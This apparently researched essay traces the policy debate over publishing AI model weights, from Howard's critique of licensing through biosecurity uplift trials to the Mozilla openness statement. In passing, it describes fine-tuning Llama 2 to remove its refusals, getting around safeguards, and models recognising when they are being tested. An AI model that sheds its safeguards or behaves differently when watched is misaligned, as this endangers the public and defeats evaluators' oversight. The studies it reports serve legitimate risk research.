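Before the proposal appeared, Anderljung and his co-author Jade Leung gave a draft to Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, for criticism. Another co-author, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism. On 10 July, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing could itself cause a catastrophe.

Howard considered two futures. If AI stops improving before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, licensing is unnecessary and may hand a valuable market to a few firms, which he thought regrettable but tolerable. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing determines who controls it. He concentrated on this second future, which catastrophic-risk groups also worry about, so pointing out how powerful AI might become would not alone answer his argument.

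Howard started from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself, just as the maker of a computer or a pen cannot guarantee that nobody will write a blackmail threat with it. Since fine-tuning can undo refusals, an open model cannot offer the safety guarantees of a closed one, even if both have the same training and data. Anderljung and colleagues largely agreed that safeguards are unreliable. But their scheme would leave a model unrestricted if it had no dangerous abilities before safeguards were added, so Howard's claim conflicts with open release only for models that have or might have such abilities. The disagreement is then about how many models that covers, and Anderljung and colleagues had suggested assuming that every new leading model might be one.

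He reasoned that if the model itself cannot be safe, the only way to prevent misuse is to restrict access to it. The company would keep the full model and offer the public a narrow service built on it, as ChatGPT is built on GPT-4. Anderljung and colleagues recommended this for sufficiently dangerous models.

Howard then argued that full access to a model is far more valuable than access through a service. People with the weights can study the model, change it and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows. A company whose secret model handles most of the world's information could influence what people believe and censor whatever it chose. Newcomers would need a board's permission to compete, and that board might become the most powerful group in the world. He thought such an imbalance of power could lead to violence and the subjection of whole societies. Unlike Scott Alexander in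 2015, Howard considered the danger of concentrated power comparable in scale to the dangers that licensing was supposed to prevent.

He added that the restrictions would not keep the technology from dangerous people. Spies and criminals could obtain weights through bribery, blackmail or theft, and hundreds of companies could afford to train a leading model. Volunteers might also train models together over the internet on their gaming computers. To prevent that, governments would have to monitor personal computers, which Shavit himself had called ethically unacceptable.

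This last argument fits poorly with his warning about monopoly. If weights leak easily, a few companies will not keep sole control of them for long, and if companies can protect them, restriction does reduce misuse. Howard answered that power would pass to a mix of companies, governments and criminals, leaving out only the law-abiding public. That is possible, but it is a different danger from control by two or three firms, and it depends on how well companies can guard their weights.

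Howard proposed regulating how people use models and leaving development alone. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, since it only calculates numbers until somebody connects it to something. He wanted the law to punish people who cause harm, require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and demand safety checks in the riskiest cases. He also wanted governments to protect the places where an attack would happen, for instance by securing machines that print DNA. Against the remaining risks, he relied on most people not being malicious, and he thought society would be safer if its best security and biology experts all had full access to the strongest models. Altman had argued much the same in 2015.

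Anderljung and colleagues had partly anticipated this view. They supported screening by DNA-synthesis companies, but as a complement to controls on models. They also noted that companies use models internally before release, which is another reason not to regulate use alone, especially where the danger is loss of control. And the threat of punishment does little to deter a hostile government or an attacker who expects to die. Howard's remedy works best for harms that are limited in scale and have an identifiable culprit.

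He had a better case when he said that the proposal neglected the difference between holding a model and renting access to it. Subsidies and waiting periods might help more companies get licenses, but everyone else would still depend on a service that the licensed companies controlled.

### Llama 2 and the Senate hearing

In July, after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2, this time without trying to restrict who could download it. The company argued that openness promotes innovation, and that it also improves safety because outsiders can test a model and help fix its problems. Joelle Pineau, its vice-president of AI research, conceded to TIME that release creates an opportunity for "someone in the basement", but said it also lets thousands of people improve the model. Meta's allies put more emphasis on concentrated power. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said the main question was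 who should make decisions about the technology, and rejected the idea that the public should trust a company because it had hired good people.

On 25 July Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), opens with the two senators' different fears. Blumenthal spoke of autonomous systems and engineered viruses, and listed licences for high-risk AI development among the rules he thought both parties could support. Hawley asked the witnesses to imagine a world in which "one or two or three corporations" controlled AI and were "basically governments unto themselves", which he called "the true nightmare". He had rebuked Meta weeks earlier for letting its weights leak, so he evidently did not think releasing weights freely would solve the problem. He wanted to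 let Americans sue AI companies, and he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to remove a legal shield that might protect those companies in court.

Hawley also questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Amodei broadly confirmed a press report that Google had invested $300 million for at least 10 per cent of the company. He said Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about hardware, since training models requires chips and the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing.

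Amodei's testimony concentrated on biological weapons. He said that existing AI tools could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed to produce them, though incompletely and unreliably, and that there was a substantial risk AI would supply the rest within two to three years. He argued that new models should have to pass rigorous tests, some of them by government security experts, before any public release. On open models, he spoke about the trend, saying of "the scaling of open source models" that "it is going down a very dangerous path", according to *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. Once a developer releases a model in an uncontrolled way, he added, "It is entirely out of your hands."

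Bengio raised open weights when asked about elections, pointing out that someone could take a large model that a company had released and cheaply fine-tune it to act as an internet troll. At first he said he did not know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited suggestions, he replied that "one immediate fix is to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He added that governments could act because very few companies could make them.

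In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) went further than he did at the hearing by proposing to restrict trained models and their source code to licensed people and organisations. But the proposal was narrower in that it applied only above "a critical threshold of competency", which he did not specify. At the hearing he named no threshold, and his immediate fix could have covered models like Llama 2.

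Bengio also took up the problem Howard had raised two weeks earlier, asking how governments could limit access without concentrating power "in the hands of a few unelected individuals and/or large profit-driven companies". He argued that a substantial fraction of licensed organisations should be bound to spread the benefits of AI, either through public funding or a duty to serve the global public good. He also proposed a network of secure laboratories in several countries to work on defences against rogue AI. Independent non-profits would ideally run them under international oversight.

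Bengio's plan comes close to what LAION had requested in March. Both wanted public money, independence from large companies and secure facilities for dangerous work. But LAION wanted the resulting models to be open to everyone, whereas Bengio would restrict the most capable ones to licence-holders and allow some defensive research to remain classified. His plan answers Howard's objection better than a simple licence would, since public institutions would hold powerful models alongside companies. It would not satisfy someone who thinks ordinary people need the weights to protect themselves from those institutions. It also depends on governments choosing the licence-holders well and enforcing their duties, and Bengio gave no details of how they would do so.

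Russell also supported licensing, but he said open-source developers should consider whether they ought to be liable for publishing things "ripe for misuse". Howard had also relied on liability, but he wanted it to apply to the person who misused a model and not normally to the person who made it. If developers were liable, a volunteer group might decide that publishing a strong model was too great a financial risk, even if it was legal.

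### The protest at Meta

The hearing did not change Meta's policy. On 24 August, Meta released Code Llama, a set of programming models built on Llama 2, and again let anyone download them. TIME reported that the best of them nearly matched GPT-4, a closed model, on coding tests.

The activists who called the September protest at Meta objected to the company giving its weights away. The pause campaign in March had addressed every laboratory training a larger model, and would have affected closed laboratories first. The protesters singled out Meta, although OpenAI had a more capable model. That choice makes sense if the main danger is that nobody can recall a published model. Anyone persuaded by Howard would have seen them as asking one of the few large companies that shared its models to behave like the companies that did not.

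## What the evidence said about the added risk of open weights

The protesters outside Meta and Jeremy Howard disagreed partly about how much a published model adds to what malicious people can already do, which nobody had measured. The protesters had a good case if it adds a lot, but if it adds little, secrecy mainly leaves the technology with a few companies, as Howard feared. From September 2023 researchers argued about how to estimate this, and a few ran experiments. Most of the experiments concerned biological weapons, the danger that Dario Amodei had stressed to the Senate.

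### The case for withholding some future models

Seger and colleagues published their paper in the same month as the protest. It concerned "highly capable" models, which perform at least as well as people across a broad range of mental tasks. They expected some of these models to pose extreme risks, such as serious physical harm or the disruption of a society's key functions. One measure they cited was tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

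To judge whether publication would help attackers more than defenders, they used a scheme by the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. The answer depends on five things:

- how likely each side is to get the same knowledge without the publication;
- how well each side can understand and apply it;
- how many extra people will work on defences;
- whether effective fixes exist;
- how easily those fixes spread.

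Publishing ordinary software tends to favour defenders, because a patch usually removes a flaw completely and automatic updates deliver it. Developers of large AI models often cannot find the cause of a harmful behaviour, and users have a reason to refuse safety updates, which often remove abilities. Seger and colleagues concluded that publishing these models would favour attackers, but called this conclusion tentative because the balance varies with the model and its use.

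The argument therefore included, from the start, how easily attackers could get the same help elsewhere, but Seger and colleagues did not measure this. They relied on a forecast and, like Anderljung and colleagues, thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models might be capable of extreme harm. They also cited Anthropic's tests of its model Claude with biosecurity experts. Anthropic judged the added danger probably small in 2023, but gave much the same two-to-three-year warning that Amodei had given the Senate. Because Anthropic sells access to closed models, there is reason to want independent confirmation of its claims.

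They recommended withholding such models "at least initially". A model too dangerous to publish one year might be safe later, once society has better defences. Their position is therefore more moderate than a ban, but it leaves open who decides when the defences are good enough.

### Other routes to the benefits of openness

Seger and colleagues also argued that developers could get much of the benefit of open release in less risky ways. They considered three benefits, which were outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control of the technology, and found that the alternatives worked better for some than for others.

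To get a model scrutinized, a developer could release successively larger versions through a controlled interface and watch how people misuse each one. If it has to add many safeguards along the way, that is a reason not to publish the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards. Developers could also invite auditors to test a model before launch, or pay members of the public to report faults. OpenAI tried paying the public with ChatGPT, offering prizes worth $20,000 in total. It received more than 1,500 submissions, but few revealed anything its own testers had missed. In all these schemes, the developer picks the auditors and can pick friendly ones, so Seger and colleagues suggested that governments make audits compulsory for large and potentially dangerous models.

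How much open weights speed up progress depends on the kind of work. They help most when people adapt models to new uses, and less with attempts to build the most capable model, which need more money and computing power than volunteers have. Safety research falls in between. Some of it only requires asking a model questions, but research on a model's inner workings requires nearly full access. For this, the paper proposed special research interfaces, or copies of the weights for vetted groups, with an independent body to decide who gets them. Without such a body, researchers would depend on the company for access, which the paper called "independence by permissions". The research interfaces hardly existed yet, and the LLaMA leak had shown that weights shared only with vetted researchers can still become public.

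Seger and colleagues distinguished between building AI, using it, profiting from it and governing it. Publishing weights widens participation most in building AI and least in governing it. Anyone could modify Llama 2, for example, but its release gave nobody outside Meta a say in what Meta trained next. Publication can also strengthen the publisher, which can add volunteers' improvements to its own products and recruit people who already know its tools. The paper's alternatives included public deliberation over major decisions, democratically chosen boards inside the laboratories, regulation, redistributive taxes, and a "windfall clause" under which companies promise to give away extraordinary profits.

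These measures would do more to share out profits and political influence than letting people download the weights. But each works only as long as a company or government keeps honouring it. Someone who has the weights on a private machine does not depend on either, and that independence was a large part of what Howard wanted to protect.

### An experiment without an internet-only group

In October 2023 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tried to test the danger directly. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a session with 17 participants, whose knowledge of biology ranged from none to graduate level. They pretended to be terrorists who wanted a dangerous virus from the past, and made their intentions obvious.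 They questioned the ordinary version of Llama 2 and one fine-tuned to remove its refusals.

The two versions represented a future model before and after publication. The ordinary one almost always refused openly malicious requests, as a well-protected future model would. The altered one nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found it much more useful. Nobody found all the required information in the one to three hours they had, though one person came close. The model's errors and invented references wasted a lot of their time.

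Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would give more people the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were. They wanted developers who published weights, or failed to protect them, to be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set size, whoever caused it. They also wanted these developers to carry insurance priced according to the model's abilities. They described themselves as outspoken supporters of transparent technology and makers of open-source software, and wrote that they "profoundly regret these findings".

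The main objection to the study is that no group attempted the task with the internet alone. All the participants could search the web and use both versions of the model, so the experiment could measure how much the safeguards withheld but not how much the model added to a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues raised this objection in February 2024, noting that the relevant information was already public. They also criticised Gopal and colleagues for not examining how easily a determined user could get around closed models' safeguards, or how well existing controls on laboratory supplies work.

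Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that a model saves time, explains difficult material to non-experts and helps people judge whether a plan is feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. They did not claim that the information was unobtainable elsewhere. Their argument is plausible, but testing it requires a comparison group that attempts the same task without a model. The experiment gives good evidence that a model's refusals can be removed once its weights are published, but its conclusion about future models is extrapolated from participants who failed at the task.

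### The six steps of marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues offered a general method for such questions, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. The table shows its six steps applied to one of their own cases, sexual images altered to show a real person without consent.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Altered sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
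| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | People had long used Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 such images with older techniques |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals across platforms |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | Users can adapt an open model to a particular person, after which non-experts can produce images easily; a closed developer can enforce limits on its service |
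| 5. Ease of new defences | How far society can adapt | Nobody can recall models that run on a phone or laptop, but platforms can act against specially adapted versions and the images themselves |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make the analysis wrong | Abuse may move to small or encrypted services, and nobody yet knows how well proposed laws would work |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk from open image models considerable and the available defences weak. These models had already harmed people. Staff from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI co-wrote the paper, and because their employers publish or host models, the finding went against their employers' interests.

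Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, rated the added risk low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had used tools for this long before language models existed, and defenders could use the new models to find and repair the same flaws. Closed models did not clearly offer more protection either, because a company cannot easily tell whether a customer who asks about a flaw wants to fix it or exploit it. When the researchers showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 code with a known flaw, both identified it. The researchers stressed that their low rating covered only the search for flaws, and that creating malicious software needed a separate analysis.

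The group then used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse. It found all of them incomplete except a study of child sexual abuse material. Gopal and colleagues had identified their threat clearly but offered no evidence of marginal risk. The passages on malicious software in the paper by Seger and colleagues also lacked this evidence. They contained no evidence that open models had contributed to attacks and no comparison with closed models or the internet. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study is not necessarily mistaken, but it cannot establish on its own that open weights make society less safe. The group also did not show that the risk was low where evidence was missing.

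Their method also has limits, most of which they acknowledged. It does not weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, so it cannot determine whether a model should be released. It covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. They set aside AI takeover scenarios, which they regarded as speculative, so people who mainly fear loss of control learn little from a low score for phishing or software flaws.

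Both papers require a comparison with what attackers could do without open weights, but they differ over what to do before anyone has made that comparison properly. Kapoor and colleagues advised governments to consider restrictions once research had reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk. Seger and colleagues wanted precautions in place before dangerous models arrived. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of the assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, called this general problem an "evidence dilemma", because early measures may prove unnecessary but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act.

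### From information to laboratory work

Two studies published in early 2024, one from the research organisation RAND and one from OpenAI, made the comparison with the internet that Gopal and colleagues had left out. According to Kapoor and colleagues, both found that language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack relative to that baseline. Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be the main obstacle, and that controls at later stages of an attack might do more good.

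These results weakened the claim that the models of the time were already dangerous. They are now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved a great deal since. The studies also tested planning and information gathering on paper, and someone with a plan may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not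 know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI users also got further through the tasks they did not finish, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to about 2.6 times as likely.

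Participants had trouble getting reliable help from the models, which often gave wrong answers on one of the more technical tasks. Novices may not have known enough to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think less of the models' help, while the group without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

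The small number of successes makes the main result weak evidence that AI has no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. They overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI would help them, which is a reason to be cautious about other forecasts in this field, including those of Seger and colleagues and of Anthropic.

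The trial provides even less evidence about open weights. The organisers blocked all models except closed ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, separate filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, were off, so participants faced fewer obstacles than ordinary customers would. In this respect they resembled users of an open model. But Hong and colleagues did not compare open models with closed ones, or include a model deliberately modified to remove its refusals.

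If some of the best closed models of mid-2025 gave novices only modest help, an open model of the same ability or less would probably not have given them much more. This inference does not extend to people with scientific training, to models adapted for the purpose, or to the more capable models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial could not show whether AI would help with those tasks.

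### How far open models trail closed ones

Results about closed models become relevant to open ones once open models catch up. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), open models have consistently been only 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed models in ability. That estimate rests on research from 2024 and 2025, including work by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that major open releases since January 2025 have narrowed the gap, so the current lag may be about six months or less.

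Both sides can cite the lag between closed and open models. If open models trail closed ones, releasing one seldom introduces a new ability. Makers of closed models have usually sold access to something similar for months, and may have learned how customers misuse it. Defenders can use that time to repair software or tighten controls on laboratory supplies. But if keeping an ability out of the wrong hands depends on a company closely monitoring its customers, that protection will last less than a year before an open model offers the same ability without supervision.

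Estimates of added risk also depend on which model is used for comparison. If an analyst compares each new open model with the one before, almost every release will look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. In a hypothetical case, ten releases that each raise a risk by 5 per cent over its previous level would together raise it by about 63 per cent. Comparing an open model with the best closed one avoids this problem, but is fair only if the closed model's safeguards are easy to get around. If they work well, the closed model gives an attacker less help, and publishing an equally capable open model adds risk that a comparison of their test scores would miss.

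### A test that both sides accept and few apply

By January 2025 the marginal-risk test had spread beyond the open-science advocates. The *International AI Safety Report*, published that month, recorded a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by how much a release raises or lowers them compared with closed models and other existing technology. Eighteen months earlier, Bengio had told the Senate that companies should avoid releasing more large pretrained models. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose authors include the director of the Center for AI Safety, called for decisions about weights to rest on rigorous cost-benefit analysis and rejected a fixed commitment to publish. It gave a model with expert-level knowledge of virology as an example of one to withhold.

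Agreement on the test did not lead to the measurements it required. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the added risk of open weights as still unclear, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked researchers to measure it.

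Risk measurements made on the day of release can go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model that can reason through problems step by step. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past the safeguards. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise warned that improvements after release can take a model well beyond what its first tests revealed. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a reassuring result may not reflect how they behave in use.

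The evidence on concentration of power is at least as thin. Kapoor and colleagues argued that open models increase competition among companies that build products on them, and reduce the risk that a flaw in one widely used model will cause failures everywhere. But they thought openness was unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply advanced chips and computing power. They admitted that nobody had documented the size of the economic benefits, and asked competition regulators to measure them. Researchers have not run a trial on market power comparable to the biology trial, and probably could not.

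### Same values, opposite verdicts

People who have to decide before the evidence is available must fill these gaps with their own estimates. The example below shows how much those estimates can matter. Ana, Ben and all the numbers in it are invented.

Two hypothetical people with the same values are deciding whether to publish a model. Both count a mass-casualty attack as 1,000 units of harm and lasting control of AI by a few companies as 400. They also agree that withholding the model would do the public 1 unit of harm through lost research and useful products. They differ only in how likely they think the two bad outcomes are. To find the expected harm, each person multiplies the change in each outcome's probability by its harm.

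| Invented estimates | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of an attack if they publish | 0.5 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| **Expected harm from publishing** | 0.005 × 1,000 = **5** | 0.001 × 1,000 = **1** |
| Added chance of lasting control by a few companies if they withhold | 0.5 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Expected cost of that added concentration | 0.005 × 400 = 2 | 0.02 × 400 = 8 |
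| Lost research and products if they withhold | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected harm from withholding** | **3** | **9** |
| Verdict | Withhold | Publish |

Suppose a convincing experiment then shows that Ben is right about the risk of attack. Ana's expected harm from publishing falls from 5 to 1, below the 3 she expects from withholding, so she now favours publishing. If the experiment instead shows that Ana is right, Ben's expected harm from publishing rises only to 5, and he still wants to publish because he expects a harm of 9 from withholding. Better evidence about misuse would therefore end their disagreement only if it pointed to a low risk. To change Ben's mind, someone would also have to persuade him that withholding this model does little to entrench the largest companies.

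A third person, Cleo, accepts all of Ana's probabilities but counts a mass-casualty attack as only 200 units of harm. For her, publishing has an expected harm of 1 and withholding 3, so she votes with Ben to publish. Evidence that Ana's probabilities are correct would bring Ben over to Ana's side but wouldn't change Cleo's vote, because she already accepts them.

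## The Bletchley summit and the Mozilla statement, October–November 2023

In late October 2023, Yann LeCun of Meta argued publicly with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heads the Future of Life Institute. The British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park three days later. LeCun told Tegmark that they would both regard control of AI by a few companies as a catastrophe. They disagreed about whether AI might wipe out humanity, and about whether rules meant to prevent that would give a few companies that control.

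### LeCun and Tegmark

On 29 October Tegmark wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that he would love to hear LeCun make "arguments rather than acronyms". The news site DailyAI reproduced the post. Tegmark thanked the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, for recognising that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the case for existential risk. He credited that case to Alan Turing, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and to Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the leading closed laboratories.

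LeCun replied to Tegmark that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing the lobbying, and accused them of attempting regulatory capture. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition for a ban on open research. If the campaign succeeded, LeCun wrote, a small number of companies would control AI, an outcome "you and I would identify as a catastrophe".

LeCun based his argument on a forecast that AI systems will hold most of human knowledge and culture. He thought such a system could reflect the whole range of that culture only if it was open, so that people everywhere could contribute to it as they do to Wikipedia. He also argued against fearing the technology. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reported that he was working on a design in which set objectives and guardrails would keep the AI under control. He added that people who want to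 regulate AI research must think the researchers incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. This argument ignores the pressure of a close race to develop AI, which Nick Bostrom had described years earlier.

LeCun had good reason to assume that Tegmark shared his fear of concentrated power, since the pause letter from Tegmark's institute had raised it in March. But this shared fear did little to bring them together. LeCun had told Tegmark's camp that its doomsday scenarios were preposterous, so he saw little risk in openness to weigh against the danger of monopoly. Tegmark took both catastrophe and monopoly seriously and had to weigh one against the other.

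The evidence for LeCun's charge of regulatory capture was mixed. Altman had proposed licensing, and Amodei had warned senators about open models. Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had formed an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But Anthropic had not backed licensing that summer. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied seeking regulatory capture.

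Other prominent people joined the dispute over the next two days. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and chief adviser to the AI Now Institute, called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies exploited to protect their position. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) collected their remarks along with Hinton's reply that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. LeCun wrote that Hinton and Bengio were helping the companies "inadvertently", objecting to the consequences of their statements rather than accusing them of bad faith.

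Hinton also mocked the case for openness: "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." The comparison would fit a model that let anyone kill as many people as a nuclear weapon can, but nobody had shown that any model in 2023 could do this. Unlike AI models, nuclear weapons also have no everyday uses that the public would lose if access were restricted.

On 1 November LeCun said that governments could regulate products, and had to in cases such as driving assistance, but he opposed regulating research and development, especially through "arbitrary limits on computation levels". Jeremy Howard had made almost the same distinction in July.

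### What Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had asked for

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), had made the fuller case for Tegmark's side a few days before the exchange. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 under the title *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Its 25 authors included the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. None listed a company as their affiliation, although a few advised AI firms or had founded them.

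LeCun had written in April that people feared AI only because they believed in a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent system dooms humanity the minute someone turns it on. The paper's argument does not depend on a hard take-off. It describes a gradual loss of control, in which people give AI systems influence voluntarily, so the systems have no need to scheme for it. Once AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies that insist on having people check each decision fall behind those that do not. They therefore hand over one important task after another until human intervention no longer works.

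Bengio and colleagues also worried about concentrated power. They warned that AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors" could entrench global inequality and make mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance easier. Several of their proposals would have been costly for the leading companies. They wanted:

- at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use;
- outside auditors to have full access to leading models from the start of development;
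- developers to carry the burden of proving that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits;
- developers to be legally accountable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

A company that wanted light regulation would be unlikely to ask for these measures, which weakens the claim that such warnings merely served the companies. But rules that burden a large firm can still help it if they burden its smaller rivals more. To limit that effect, the paper asked regulators to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, and to concentrate on the few most powerful systems.

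The paper says that governments must be ready to license the development of "exceptionally capable future AI systems", require access controls, and demand security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state. It never mentions open models, but a developer who has to protect model weights from foreign intelligence services cannot also post them on Hugging Face. The proposals would therefore have prevented the open release of the most capable systems until adequate protections existed. They would not have affected the ordinary models of 2023.

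The *Science* version also suggests how people who disagree about the speed of AI progress could agree on policy. Governments would write strict rules in advance that took effect only when AI reached specified capabilities and relaxed if progress slowed. Someone who expected slow progress could accept such rules because they would seldom apply. This partly meets LeCun's objection to limits on computation, since the trigger is what a model can do, but it does not address his objection to any regulation of AI development.

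### A close reading of the Mozilla statement

The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out the week of the summit and was much milder than the posts on X. It calls for making openness, transparency and broad access a global priority, and it admits that malicious people can abuse openly available models and that developers who lack the skill or resources can deploy them badly.

The signatories reply that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They are right about proprietary technology, but they do not address two problems specific to open weights: nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards.

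The Mozilla statement's most combative sentence calls it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society from large-scale harm. Because of the word "only", someone who wanted to publish almost every model and withhold a few exceptional ones could agree with the sentence, as could Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors.

The signatories warn that rushing towards the "wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power in ways that hurt competition and innovation. This is a much smaller claim than LeCun's about democracy and culture or Howard's about the subjection of whole societies. Many supporters of licensing shared this economic worry. The phrase "wrong kind" also implies that there is a right kind of regulation, which the signatories do not describe.

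They list three purposes for which they want investment in openness:

1. helping independent researchers understand what AI can do and what harm it causes;
2. increasing public scrutiny, partly by giving regulators tools to monitor large systems;
3. making it easier for new, responsible developers to enter the market.

Open weights matter most for the third. Auditors and academics with deep access to a closed model could achieve much of the first two, but newcomers usually need another developer's weights to build on.

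The statement makes very few policy demands. It does not mention weights, ask governments to exempt open models from regulation, or ask them to guarantee a right to publish models. It also does not reject licensing by name, set a capability level above which developers should be careful, or say who should pay for the investment. It does not settle how developers should manage and release open models, and it treats the meaning of "open" as still under debate.

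Because the statement was vague, Mozilla and its allies could attract signatories who would not have agreed on a bill. The vagueness also makes the statement weak evidence of what the signatories would have accepted or refused in negotiations.

### The people who signed

By 7 November more than 1,500 people had signed the statement, and the total later reached 1,821. The 82 signatories whom the organisers listed first were a varied group.

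| Group | Examples from the first 82 names |
|---|---|
| Companies that publish or host models | Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau (Meta); Arthur Mensch and Cédric O (Mistral); Julien Chaumond (Hugging Face) |
| Investors | Anjney Midha (Andreessen Horowitz); John Borthwick (Betaworks) |
| Non-profit AI laboratories | Stella Biderman (EleutherAI); Jenia Jitsev (LAION); Luca Soldaini (Allen Institute for AI) |
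| Open-source and free-knowledge organisations | Stefano Maffulli (Open Source Initiative); Brian Behlendorf (Linux Foundation); Jimmy Wales (Wikimedia Foundation) |
| Critics of large technology companies | Amba Kak (AI Now Institute); Joy Buolamwini (Algorithmic Justice League) |
| Digital-rights groups | Corynne McSherry (Electronic Frontier Foundation); Brett Solomon (Access Now) |
| Current and former officials | Jean-Noël Barrot (France); Audrey Tang (Taiwan); Nicole Wong (United States) |
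| University researchers | Arvind Narayanan (Princeton); Shayne Longpre (MIT); Aaron Gokaslan (Cornell), who had helped copy GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Journalism | Maria Ressa (Rappler); Nabiha Syed (The Markup) |

Eight of the 82 listed signatories gave an affiliation with some part of Mozilla, three with Mistral, and two each with Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and LAION. Only a small part of the list therefore came from companies with a direct commercial interest in open models. This is a reason not to dismiss the statement as Meta's lobbying, although the organisers chose which names to display, and a diverse list also helps the companies on it.

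The signatories also included people who disagreed about Meta. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League could support the same text as Meta because closed control by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was bad for all of them. Meta would face stronger competitors, and its critics would have fewer systems to examine.

### Signing both statements

At least two of the 82 signatories, Audrey Tang and Bruce Schneier, had also signed the extinction statement in May. Two others, Irina Rish and Blake Richards, worked at Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio was a professor.

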